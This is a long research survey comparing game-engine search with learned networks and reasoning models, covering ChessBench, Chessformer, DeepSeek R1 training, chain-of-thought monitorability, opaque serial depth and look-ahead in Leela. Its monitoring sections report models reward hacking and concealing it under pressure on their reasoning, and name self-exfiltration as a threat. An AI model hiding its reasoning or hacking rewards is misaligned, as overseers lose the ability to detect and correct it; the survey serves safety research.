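Ruoss and colleagues ran most of their ablations, experiments that change one ingredient at a time, on networks of about 9 million parameters and data from 1 million games. Networks trained to predict action values did best, solving 83.3% of a smaller puzzle set, against 77.5% for state values and 65.7% for behavioral cloning. But each position supplies one state value and about 30 action values, so the action-value network had far more data. When all three had 40 million examples, action values and state values were about level, and behavioral cloning was about 250 Elo points behind. The researchers suspect that behavioral cloning did worse because naming only the best move discards too much information about the others. AlphaZero avoids this by training on each move's share of search visits.

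A stronger teacher made no clear difference. When Stockfish had ten times as long to judge each move, the student solved 83.3% of the puzzles instead of 84.0%. The choice of positions mattered much more. The same openings recur in real games, so Ruoss and colleagues removed duplicate positions. When they kept the duplicates, the student's puzzle score fell from 83.3% to 49.9%.

They also varied the number of layers while holding the number of parameters fixed. If a transformer does something like a search from layer to layer, extra layers might let it search deeper. Going from 8 layers to 16 raised the puzzle score slightly, from 79.5% to 81.3%, but 32 layers brought it back to 79.5%. These results give little support to the idea of a deeper internal search, though they don't rule out a shallow one. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) did find look-ahead inside Leela's policy network, in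 *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*.

The clearest sign of dependence on the training data came from Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces on the back row before the game. The rules are otherwise nearly the same, but the 9-million-parameter network's rating against programs fell from 2054 to 1539.

### Where it failed

Some of the network's failures came from how the researchers set up the task. The network receives only the current position, so it can't detect that a move will repeat a position for the third time and allow a draw. The researchers had the surrounding program treat such moves as worth 50%, but the network could still reach positions where repetition was unavoidable.

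It also had trouble finishing games that it had almost won. The labels give every forced checkmate a value of 100%, whether it takes three moves or five. The network could start on one checkmate, switch to another on the next move, and eventually draw or even lose. To prevent this, the program used Stockfish whenever the network valued its top five moves at more than 99%. The bot that earned the grandmaster rating therefore used some tree search, though only when it was already winning easily.

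The network was also slow, taking 57 milliseconds per move on average, while Leela took 116 milliseconds with a search of 400 visits. Ruoss and colleagues add that they can't rule out weaknesses that an opponent would find by playing the bot repeatedly. Wang and colleagues had already shown, by attacking KataGo, that a much stronger system can have such weaknesses.

### Chess networks since ChessBench

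The best searchless results found for 2025 and 2026 are in *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), which describes the transformer design that Leela now uses. Whereas the ChessBench networks receive the board as a line of text, Chessformer treats each of the 64 squares as a token and adjusts how strongly squares influence one another according to the position. For example, two corners of the board can be closely connected when a bishop stands on the diagonal between them.

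Monroe and colleagues trained a version with 191 million parameters on games that an earlier Leela had played against itself, in which it searched 600 positions per move. In a tournament rated on approximately the ChessBench scale, the new version's policy reached 2374 with a single forward pass per move, compared with 2299 for the 270-million-parameter ChessBench network, and used less than a fiftieth of the computation. When the new version instead evaluated the position after each legal move, it reached 2466.

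The new network also strengthened the full engine. When Monroe and colleagues ran Leela's search program with it instead of an older network of similar size, the engine gained between 105 and 112 Elo points, depending on the thinking time. By comparison, Stockfish gained about 46 points in the 14 months between versions 16 and 17. Leela versions with Chessformer networks later won three online tournaments that included Stockfish. These results are good evidence that the network limits how strong a searching engine can become.

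But the same experiments show the search making up for a weak network. The new network's policy was 278 points stronger than the old one's without search, and about 110 points stronger with it. Draws between very strong players compress ratings, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the search probably corrected many of the older network's mistakes.

### Exchanging search for training

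In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how far training can replace search in Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of the board. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-type networks of different sizes on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saving copies at different stages of training. He then had the copies trained on 9×9 boards play using search trees of 1 to 512 positions.

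For a fixed playing strength, ten times as much computation in training reduced the computation needed during play by a factor of about fifteen. This held down to a tree with a single position, which is the network playing alone. At that rate, cutting the computation during play by a factor of 64 would take about 34 times as much computation in training.

Jones had expected search to need much less compute for the same gain in strength. His explanation for the result is that a search improves the answer to only one position, while training has to improve the answers to all positions at once. Training therefore takes more compute, but every later game benefits from it.

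This is the best quantitative support for the view that search and learned skill are interchangeable. But it comes from small networks playing a simple game, and the strongest of them already matched perfect play on the 9×9 board. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites similarly smooth gains from training in Connect Four and Pentago, but those results don't establish that training can replace search in chess or language.

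### The same loop in language models

Reasoning models learn from their own attempts, as AlphaZero does. An early method called STaR had a language model write solutions to problems, kept the chains of thought that led to correct answers, and trained the model on them. The improved model then wrote the next batch.

The Chinese company DeepSeek used a more general version for its reasoning models. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describes the training of R1-Zero, which started from an ordinary pretrained model. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. A program checked them, for example by comparing a mathematical result with the known solution or running code against tests. It also gave some reward for following the required format. The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, then scored each answer by how much better it did than the others:

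advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and each correct answer earns 1 and each wrong one 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The advantage sets how strongly training reinforces or discourages each answer. Limits on the size of each update keep the model from changing too fast.

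R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the whole run. DeepSeek-AI had skipped the usual training on human-written solutions because it expected human examples to restrict what the model could discover.

DeepSeek also trained smaller models on the results, much as Ruoss and colleagues had trained a transformer on Stockfish's judgements. For a small model, copying what a stronger system had found by exploring worked better than exploring itself. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on text that the finished R1 had helped to generate scored 72.6% on the same competition, while a Qwen model of that size that went through reinforcement learning itself scored 47.0%.

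### Where the parallel breaks

AlphaZero gets a separate training target for every position. In the worked example, eight visits were enough to move the policy from A towards B before the game finished. R1-Zero's training gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so it reinforces a pointless detour in a correct solution and discourages all ten steps of a wrong solution even if nine were good. Over many samples, training should still reinforce the useful steps overall, because they appear more often in correct answers, but this takes far more attempts than backing up values through a tree.

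The rules of chess also give a program an exact simulator of the game. When a language model adds a sentence to its chain of thought, the change to the text is just as exact, but there is no rule for checking whether the sentence is true or brings the model closer to a solution. When the model acts outside its own text, such as by sending an email, it also has to predict what other people will do.

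AlphaZero can also begin with random parameters, because even a game of random moves ends in a result it can learn from, whereas a language model must already succeed occasionally. In DeepSeek's early experiments, models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters made no meaningful progress on the AIME problems, while models with 32 billion or more did. A 7-billion-parameter model with prior training in mathematics later improved too, which suggests that starting skill matters as well as size.

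The rules of chess also determine the result of any finished game. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero only on tasks with checkable answers because, in its experience, models learn to exploit a neural network that grades their reasoning. Essays and advice usually have no exact checker.

### Why DeepSeek gave up on tree search

DeepSeek tried to add tree search to language model training. Its engineers prompted a model to divide its answers into marked steps so that MCTS could branch at each one. A separate value model scored partial solutions to guide the search. The engineers then trained both models on the solutions the search found, hoping that repeated rounds would produce improvement like AlphaZero's.

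The researchers ran into two problems. The number of possible continuations was vastly larger than in chess, so they limited how far the search could expand each point in the tree, which often left it stuck on mediocre solutions. They also found it very hard to train a value model that could judge partial solutions accurately. Because this model guides every step of the search, its errors affected everything the search produced, and repeated rounds did not steadily improve the results.

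DeepSeek-AI cautions that the method may still work despite these failures. It reports that MCTS can help a finished model answer questions when a good value model is available, and suggests that it could complement R1's written reasoning. R1 solved 79.8% of the AIME problems on a single attempt and 90.0% at least once in 64 attempts, so a better way of exploring and choosing answers could have helped.

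A system can estimate the value of a partial solution without a value model by completing the solution many times and counting the successes. Older Go programs judged positions in a similar way. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that using this method on a mathematics problem took up to 20 million tokens for one tree, at a cost of about $100. AlphaZero gets an estimate from a single forward pass.

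*DeepSearch* (2025) puts MCTS back into the training loop. It argues that ordinary sampling keeps returning to the same likely solutions, while a tree can direct effort to promising branches. If the search finds no correct solution, the model trains on the wrong solution it was most confident in, to learn from the mistake. R1's success shows that a reasoning model can be trained without tree search, but not whether tree search would have improved it.

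### How much search still adds

However, the searchless chess networks learned from search. Every ChessBench label records the result of a Stockfish search, and Monroe and colleagues trained on moves that Leela had chosen by searching. The network in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) also learned from an engine that searches, Stockfish 17. Monroe and colleagues found in early experiments that the design of the teacher's network hardly affected the student, and concluded that the teacher's strength when it searches matters far more.

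A large gap also remains after training. The table gives each network's expected score against an engine that searches, calculated from the ratings with the Elo formula. Ruoss and colleagues measured all the chess ratings in one tournament. The Go ratings are on a separate scale.

| Network without search | Rating | Engine with search | Rating | Network's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | 3055 | Same network with search | 5185 | Below 0.001% |
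| AlphaZero policy, 2020 version | 1777 | AlphaZero, 400 visits | 2470 | 1.8% |
| Leela policy, 2024 | 2292 | Leela, 400 visits | 2858 | 3.7% |
| Leela value, 2024 | 2418 | Leela, 400 visits | 2858 | 7.4% |
| ChessBench, 270 million parameters, 2024 | 2299 | Stockfish 16, 50 ms per legal move | 2711 | 8.5% |

Even the ChessBench network, which was built to play without search, would score less than one point in ten games against its own teacher, which is rated 412 Elo points higher. Ruoss and colleagues say it's unclear whether making the network bigger would be enough to close the gap. Going from 136 million to 270 million parameters gained 40 Elo points. If every further doubling gained as much, closing the gap would take about ten more doublings, or some 280 billion parameters. This is only a rough extrapolation, and the Chessformer results show that a better design can do more than extra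 size.

Leela's policy network alone failed 11.4% of the puzzles, while Leela with 400 visits failed 0.4%. The ChessBench network failed 4.6% and its teacher 0.2%. Both networks solved most puzzles but failed more than 20 times as often as the engines that search. For safety, these failures matter more than average performance, because an attacker needs to find only one position where the network is wrong, and an unlucky user could reach one by chance.

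The reply doesn't fully refute the view, since a network that learned from search can still play without search. But a finding about a complete engine depends partly on the search correcting the network's mistakes. It carries over to a language model only if something in the model also corrects mistakes, and the obvious candidate is the model's written reasoning.

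## The view that written reasoning takes the place of the search tree

An engine's search tree improves its play and leaves a record that people can inspect. On one view, a reasoning model's chain of thought does both as well. If so, an overseer who reads it could often spot a harmful plan before the model acts on it, much as someone who inspects the tree can see which move an engine is about to choose.

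*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, contains the best-known argument for relying on the text in this way. They propose that an automated monitor read a model's chain of thought and flag suspicious passages, so that developers can block the action, replace it with a safer one or look more closely. They don't discuss game engines, but anyone who wants to treat the text as a substitute for the tree needs their argument.

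### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

A language model can use its own text as working memory, and Korbak and colleagues argue that it must do so for long reasoning. Inside a transformer, information moves up through the layers and from earlier tokens to later ones, but never from a later layer back to an earlier one. A calculation that needs more consecutive steps than the layers can perform must therefore pass through the text.

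This shows that the text must contain information, but not that people can understand it, since a model could in principle give ordinary words private meanings. The second premise is that pretraining on human writing teaches a model to use words roughly as people do. Korbak and colleagues combine the two premises into the externalized reasoning property, which says that a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory for sufficiently difficult tasks, and that people can understand that chain of thought by default.

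Korbak and colleagues distinguish between a necessity to think out loud and a propensity to do so. A model may write out the sum of 17 and 25 even though it could answer at once, but it has to write out its reasoning when a task takes hundreds of steps that each depend on the one before. The distinction matters because a model could conceal its reasoning by leaving out optional text, but it couldn't do the task without the necessary text. Models have written phrases such as "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in their training rewards, but Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear whether necessity or propensity explains such cases. When the text is optional, a monitor can still catch misbehavior, but a clean chain of thought is not strong evidence that the model is safe.

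Much therefore depends on whether the worst harms require long reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think many of them do, especially those that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection, such as a model secretly copying itself off its developer's servers. They concede that other dangerous actions need little reasoning, and that this will matter more as people trust AI systems with more high-stakes tasks. For example, a model with authority over a company's payments could do serious damage in one step.

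A hard task doesn't guarantee that a model will write down the harmful part of its reasoning. The architecture limits how long a piece of unwritten reasoning can be, but not what it is about. If a plan takes 40 steps, a model might write down the 38 harmless ones and work out the two harmful ones inside a forward pass.

### How much reasoning can stay hidden

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) quantified this limit in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They treat a model as a circuit of simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and mark the points that people can read, normally the tokens. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path between marked points. Operations that run in parallel don't add to it, so a million simultaneous multiplications count as one step. The formal definition uses the shallowest circuit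 of reasonable size that computes the same function. That circuit usually can't be found, so the researchers calculate an upper bound from the network's own structure.

Their small example has one input, one output and two hidden layers of four neurons each. Each neuron in the first layer takes two steps, multiplying the input by a weight and then applying a simple cutoff function. Each neuron in the second layer takes four steps. It multiplies its four inputs by their weights in parallel (one step), adds the results in pairs (two steps) and applies the cutoff (one step). The output takes one step of multiplication and two of addition, so the total depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

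For Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, the bound is

11,322 + 20 · log₂ T

where T is the number of tokens in the text. At the maximum text length this comes to 11,662, and doubling the length adds only 20 steps. A longer chain of thought thus gives the model much more readable working memory but hardly any more hidden depth. These are elementary arithmetic steps, however, and the model may use far fewer of them in a row, so the figure doesn't reveal how many moves ahead it could plan without writing.

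Other architectures weaken the limit. In a recurrent network, which passes a hidden state from each token to the next, the depth grows in proportion to the length of the text. It can grow faster if the model feeds its final activations back into its first layer instead of writing a token, because the hidden path then runs through all the layers each time. If a model has a permanent memory that nobody can read, the depth has no bound. Korbak and colleagues had already named such architectures as one way to lose the externalized reasoning property.

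The calculation also depends on what counts as readable. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, proposes a rule. A model's tokens count as readable if it first learned to produce them from material that people can understand, and if developers have not since added new kinds of output or modified the model to treat the tokens as some other kind of data. A system that samples several tokens, adds up their numerical representations and feeds the sum back into the model would fail this test.

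Developers can apply the rule before they train a model, so it can help them decide what to build. But it doesn't account for the effects of ordinary reinforcement learning, which can make the text illegible. A low score means that long reasoning has to pass through tokens that began as language, but it doesn't guarantee that people can still follow them. Sheffield and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the score alongside direct tests of monitoring.

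These questions became urgent in September 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The Information reported that Astra used recurrent depth, a technique in which the model runs some of its layers several times before it writes a token (Fortune, 2026). Safety researchers worried that more of its reasoning would stay hidden. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of computation in the company's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4" (quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*). If so, the argument from architecture still applies to Astra about as well as to older models, though the figure is OpenAI's own. Pachocki added that monitoring was fragile and getting harder for reasons unrelated to architecture.

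### What search looks like in text

A reasoning model can do something like search by writing. It proposes a step, checks it against the conditions of the problem, and then continues or backtracks. If several lines of reasoning pass these checks, it may compare them before answering.

Researchers have trained some models directly on the steps of a search. In 2024, the Stream of Search project trained a language model on written-out searches for solutions to number puzzles, including the dead ends. Searchformer, a transformer from the same year, learned from the steps that A*, a classic path-finding algorithm, took to solve mazes and box-pushing puzzles. DeepSeek, by contrast, did not prescribe a search procedure for R1-Zero.

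*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) provides clear evidence that writing can make deeper planning possible. Its task uses a diagram with several equally long branches leading out from a center. The model receives the connections in the diagram and the end point of one branch, and must name the first point on that branch. Since all the branches look alike near the center, it has to trace the whole path. Without writing, even the best models managed at most eight steps. Models trained to write the path backwards from the end point solved twenty-step problems after only 20 training updates. For problems of this kind, a monitor could read the whole path. But because the researchers taught the models what to write, the experiment doesn't show that a model would produce an equally orderly record by itself.

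In *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025) found much less order in the traces of that year's models. They chose eight tasks whose steps a program can check, such as listing every distinct ordering of some items, and told the models to write their reasoning in a fixed format. Some traces skipped whole regions of the problem or returned to the wrong point after a dead end. Others used information that an earlier step had made out of date. In the 24 Game, where the player combines four numbers to make 24, one model alternated between the same two attempts 90 times until it ran out of tokens.

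In the ordering task, all six models found a smaller share of the answers as the problem grew, including OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1. Lu and colleagues use a simple formula to explain why such weaknesses can stay out of sight on easy tests. Suppose a problem requires d two-way decisions and has m solutions. If the model keeps the necessary branch open with probability q at each decision after the first, its chance of finding at least one solution is

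1 − (1 − q^(d−1))^m

With q at 0.9 and ten solutions, the chance is 99.3% at a depth of 10, 77% at a depth of 20 and under 6% at a depth of 50. On a test with only shallow problems, this model would look almost perfect. The formula treats the solutions as independent, but in a real tree they share early branches. One omission can therefore remove several solutions, so the true chance would be lower.

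The study is weak evidence about how well models explore in late 2026, because its fixed format may have hurt the six models' performance and newer models have since replaced them. But it illustrates that no program organizes a language model's exploration as one does in a game engine, and better models don't change this. An engine's log records zero visits to a move only if the search never tried it. If a chain of thought leaves out an option, the model may have overlooked it or considered it without writing anything down.

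### Tree and text, part by part

| Part | Engine's search tree | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Node | A position, stored separately with its moves and their statistics | All the text so far, with no fixed boundary between one state and the next |
| Value estimate | A number from the value network for every new position | Sometimes a remark such as "too late", often nothing |
| Backup | The program adds each new value to the average of every move on the path | No fixed procedure; later tokens may or may not take a remark into account |
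| Return to another branch | A score for each move decides where the next visit goes | The model writes that it is going back and has to reconstruct the earlier state |
| Stopping rule | The visits run out, or no other move can catch the leader | The model ends its reasoning, or reaches a limit on tokens |
| Final choice | The root move with the most visits | Whatever the model writes next, given all the text |

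The text does have one advantage over the tree. A remark such as "too late" gives a reason, whereas a value of 0.1 in an engine's log does not. But a short invented example shows how much less the text settles. Suppose someone asks a model for the cheapest way to get a parcel delivered by Friday, and it writes:

1. Courier A costs £18 and delivers on Thursday. That works.
2. The post costs £6 but delivers on Saturday. Too late.
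3. Back to couriers. Courier C costs £11 and delivers on Friday. That works, and it's cheaper than A.
4. Let me check A again. Thursday, £18. Yes, that works.
5. Answer: courier A.

Steps 1 to 4 contain everything needed to choose courier C. In a search program, the discovery in step 3 would have raised C's value, and the program would have compared the options by a fixed rule at the end. Here nothing stored the comparison. Step 4 added no information, but it put courier A back into the most recent text, which may have made A more likely as the answer. The model might also have chosen A because of something not written in the trace, such as a bias from training. We can't determine from the trace which explanation is right.

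Lu and colleagues observed mismatches of this kind. Claude Sonnet 3.7 explored many candidate solutions in the 24 Game, but its summary of those attempts included only a small subset. A monitor can at least detect a contradiction between the reasoning and the answer. If step 3 were missing, the choice of courier A would look reasonable, and the monitor would have no reason to flag it.

Developers can restore some of the missing parts by running a real search program over pieces of text, as DeepSeek tried with MCTS. *Don't Get Lost in the Trees* (2025) examines a simpler method, in which the program always picks the unexplored partial solution with the highest score and has the language model write several possible next steps.

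Such a program can keep two lines open and return to the first if the second fails, as *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) explains. It also keeps an exact log of the scores and choices. The same survey warns that errors in the scores can compound, as DeepSeek found. The log also covers only the choices between pieces of text, so the language model's reasoning within each piece is no more reliable as a record than it would be without the program.

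### A product of training, not a log

An engine's log is trustworthy because the program that runs the search also records it. A model's chain of thought is a product of training, like everything else the model writes, so training could change the text without changing the behavior the text is supposed to reveal.

Defenders of monitoring accept that training shapes the written reasoning, but argue that the usual method gives the model no direct reason to make it misleading. Korbak and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning normally rewards only the final answer, so the reasoning can contain things that training would penalize in an answer, such as an intention to cheat. Pachocki (2026) makes the same argument in *An Alien Mind* and says OpenAI hid the chain of thought from users of o1-preview, its first reasoning model, partly to protect it from pressure to look acceptable. Defenders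 also argue that the reasoning does not have to be complete, because a monitor that catches only some bad plans is still useful as one safeguard among several.

This is a good reply as long as developers keep to that method, but Korbak and colleagues list several ways in which training could still spoil the text:

- **More reinforcement learning.** If only the answer counts, a model may gradually stop writing in understandable language.
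- **Direct grading.** Developers may reward reasoning for being short, following a certain style or containing nothing offensive, and the text may then reflect the model's decisions less faithfully.
- **Indirect pressure.** The same network writes the reasoning and the answer, so training that makes answers look good can also change the reasoning. Developers who use a monitor to find and fix flaws in training may, over many rounds, favor models whose cheating the monitor misses.

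The evidence on direct grading is mixed. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a small experiment from Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon. Google studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. When training put pressure on the chain of thought, the share of hacks the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Signs of hacking in the solutions became more common, while words about hacking became rarer. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. That comparison is good evidence that the pressure made the model hide its hacking.

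OpenAI also discovered that it had accidentally graded chains of thought while training some of its models, and concluded that this probably had no substantial effect on monitoring. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* found the evidence largely convincing and estimated that it removed 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have added. Together, the two cases suggest that the effect depends on how much pressure there is and what it rewards, but they don't establish how much pressure is safe.

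Training can also make written reasoning easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. The method doesn't use a monitor during training, so the model has none to learn to fool. Bakker and Anwar tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, and monitoring improved for all three. This strengthens the connection between reasoning and answer, but that connection is still learned, and later training could weaken it again.

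The laboratories have become less confident in the property since 2025. Pachocki writes that OpenAI can rely on it less and less, for three reasons. Models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use, some of which developers have to supervise. They are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. Better pretraining also makes them more capable without any written reasoning. OpenAI found in its own tests that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) expect the decline to continue as models grow more intelligent. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

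Pachocki's third reason is the most serious problem for the comparison with a search tree. Developers can try to keep supervision away from the reasoning and can train models to write more informatively. But as models become able to do more within a forward pass, only longer tasks will force them to write anything down, and fewer dangerous tasks will be long enough.

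## Whether game networks look ahead without a search program

People reach grandmaster strength in chess by calculating moves ahead, but the ChessBench network reached it with almost no help from a search program. It may have learned so many patterns that it doesn't need to calculate, or training may have built some form of calculation into its layers. Finding a hidden search in a game network would weaken Millidge's claim that amortized systems are safer and show researchers what to look for in a language model.

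### What would count as evidence

Since moves alone don't show whether a system plans, researchers look inside the network for three things:

- **Representation.** A probe can read future moves from the activations.
- **Use.** Changing those activations changes the move the network plays.
- **Comparison.** The network works out several lines, and where they lead decides between them.

Erik Jenner, lead author of *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, distinguishes look-ahead from search in a post about the paper. A network is looking ahead if it represents and uses the future moves of a single line, while search also requires comparing lines. For example, a network that followed one promising line, found that it failed, and then fell back on a safe move by rule of thumb would be looking ahead but arguably not searching.

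A network compares moves in this sense only if its ranking of them depends on the positions they lead to. Ranking alone isn't enough, because every policy network ranks moves when it gives them probabilities.

### How Jenner and colleagues tested Leela

Jenner and colleagues studied a Leela network with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, without its search program. It has a Lichess rating above 2600 when it uses one forward pass per move. Like Chessformer, it treats each square as a token, so researchers can examine what it stores on each square. Its score for a move depends only on the final activations of the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on (the target square). The researchers guessed that the network would also store information about future moves on the squares where those moves start and end.

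In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn has to capture it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. The rook move is the third, counting each player's turn as one move. If the network looks ahead, h4 should affect its choice of the knight move, even though the rook is still on d4 at that point.

The researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and dropped those that a smaller, weaker Leela network could solve, since simple patterns are probably enough to solve them. They also dropped the puzzles that the main network failed, because nobody could know which of the many wrong lines to look for in its activations. About 22,500 puzzles (2.5%) remained, and many of them involve sacrifices. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the square the player has just moved to, compared with 47% in the original set.

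To find out which squares mattered, Jenner and colleagues used activation patching. They made a copy of each puzzle with one small change, such as an added or missing piece, and ran the network on it. They then ran the network on the original puzzle, but replaced the activations of one square in one layer with those from the altered copy. If the probability of the winning move fell, that square held information the network needed. They selected changes that strongly affected the main network but hardly affected the weaker one, so that the original and altered puzzles would differ in a subtle way.

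In the early layers, the square with the changed piece mattered most, and in the last layers the target square of the first move did. The architecture makes both results unsurprising. But in the middle layers, the target square of the third move stood out. Patching it in layer 10 reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average. The log odds of a probability p are

ln(p / (1 − p))

so this reduction takes a move from 50% to 13%, or from 90% to 58%. For comparison, the researchers took the most influential of the 61 other squares in each puzzle. Patching that square reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which takes a move from 50% to 37%.

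### How information travels between squares

The next step was to find how information about the third move reaches the first. In a transformer, attention heads carry information between positions, which are squares in this network. Each head has a table of weights that sets how much information each square takes from every other. The network has 360 heads with 4,096 weights each, or about 1.5 million in total.

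One attention head in layer 12 mattered far more than any other. In 29.8% of the puzzles, its largest weight carried information from the target square of the third move to the target square of the first. Setting this single weight to zero reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

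Other heads connect squares that a particular piece could move between. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. They suspected the network uses these heads to compute what a piece will do after it lands. When the third move was a rook move, they blocked the rook heads from carrying information out of that move's target square, except back to the square the rook came from. The log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles tested. Blocking the heads for other pieces in the same way had little effect.

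Finally, they trained a probe to find the target square of the third move. It was right 92% of the time when it read the activations after layer 12. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a network with random parameters, so the trained network must supply most of the information.

In the podcast interview *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner told Filan that the probe alone would not have convinced him. The probe is clearly about future moves, but it shows only a correlation. The interventions show what the network uses, but connecting them with look-ahead takes interpretation. Together, the probe and the interventions make a good case that the network looks ahead in many of these puzzles.

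Some of the selected puzzles, however, showed no effect. The target square of the opponent's reply mattered much less than that of the third move, and the researchers don't know why. Jenner told Filan that removing what the probe had found often harmed the network's play, but so did other changes to the activations. His team also could not use the probe to make the network choose a different move.

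### Longer lines and alternative lines

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) tested whether the same network looks further ahead. The fifth move affected the network's choice in most types of five-move puzzle. Evidence for the seventh move, the player's own fourth, was weaker. A probe for it had low accuracy, though higher than on a random network, and Cruz concluded that the seventh move is near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

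The head in layer 12 carries information back from these later moves too. It responds most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved and the player continues on another square. Its response is much the same whether this sequence begins with the first move or the third. This suggests a reusable mechanism, because memorizing each combination separately wouldn't require similar responses in the two cases. But the mechanism isn't fully general, since the head matters more in puzzles that end in checkmate, while another head in the same layer is more active in the rest.

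Cruz also tested whether the network compares alternative lines, using 609 puzzles with two good first moves to which the network gave about equal probability. When he patched the square where one line would continue on its third move, the other line's first move often became more likely. This shows that the network looks ahead along both lines. It is weaker evidence that the network compares them, because the probabilities of all moves must add up to 1, so anything that makes one of two leading moves less likely will tend to make the other more likely.

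Jenner described a test to Filan that avoids this problem. In puzzles with two ways to begin a checkmate, his team blocked one way and found that the network still rated the position as winning. When they blocked both, the rating fell by more than the two separate effects combined. Ratings of positions don't have to add up to a fixed total, so this looks more like the network is really calculating that either way would work. But his team tried the test on only a few puzzles and never developed it into a full experiment.

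*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) is the largest analysis of how Leela handles competing moves. The researchers approximated each layer of a newer Leela network with a large set of simple units called features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features have a clear meaning, such as "an opposing rook defends this square". For each of the network's two most probable moves, the researchers listed the 100 features that most affected that move's probability.

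The two lists overlapped by 7% on average, or about 13 features. When the network was confident in its choice, the overlap fell below 2%, or about three features. In those positions, removing a feature changed later features on its own list by 67% on average, but those on the other list by only 2%.

The network seems to work out candidate moves side by side and mostly independently. In MCTS, a good result for move B takes visits away from move A, but Lin and colleagues found little sign that the network's work on one line redirects its work on another. They note that this separation fits the network's design, which scores each move from its start and end squares.

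An example from the study shows that this process can be unreliable. White could give checkmate at once by taking a pawn with the queen, but the network gave that move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture. When Lin and colleagues removed a white pawn that was near White's king and had no part in the checkmate, the probability of the checkmating move rose to 91.7%. They suggest that the network had given too much weight to defense. A search program that tried the queen move even once would detect the checkmate by applying the rules.

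### Look-ahead or very detailed patterns

A commenter on Jenner's post argued that none of the original experiments can distinguish look-ahead from very detailed pattern recognition. On this account, the network learns that a knight move to g6 often wins when the king is on h8 and a rook can reach the h-file. With more training, it learns the exceptions, such as a black knight that guards h4. Such a network would need information about h4 just as much as one that looks ahead, so patching h4 would harm both. If an exception never came up in training, a network that relies on patterns would play the knight move anyway, while one that looks ahead would find that the checkmate fails.

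Jenner replied that patterns can be more or less general. A network could learn the trick for the h-file only, for any file, or for trapping a queen as well as a king. He would place Leela somewhere in the middle, since some of its heads perform the same function in many kinds of position. The commenter answered that even a very broad pattern is not look-ahead, because almost every combination in a long forced line is new.

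The critic then tested the Leela network on composed chess problems, which are unlike positions from ordinary games. He selected 1,895 problems with a single winning move, and the network found it in just over half. He reasoned that if the network had found the winning line, its value estimate should also be high. But in the checkmate problems it solved, it gave White only about a 40% chance of winning, compared with about 30% in those it failed. It also solved long checkmates more often than short ones, although longer lines should be harder to calculate.

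Jenner answered that many of these problems are too hard for the network, which may find the first move because it looks natural. He had tried to exclude such lucky guesses from his own selection by dropping every puzzle that a weaker network solved. The result for long checkmates is also ambiguous, because composers of short problems often choose a surprising first move. The low winning chances are stronger evidence against look-ahead, because the network often seems to play a winning move without having worked out that it wins. The critic conceded that the network might rely mostly on patterns and occasionally benefit from look-ahead, and Jenner also thinks it plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength.

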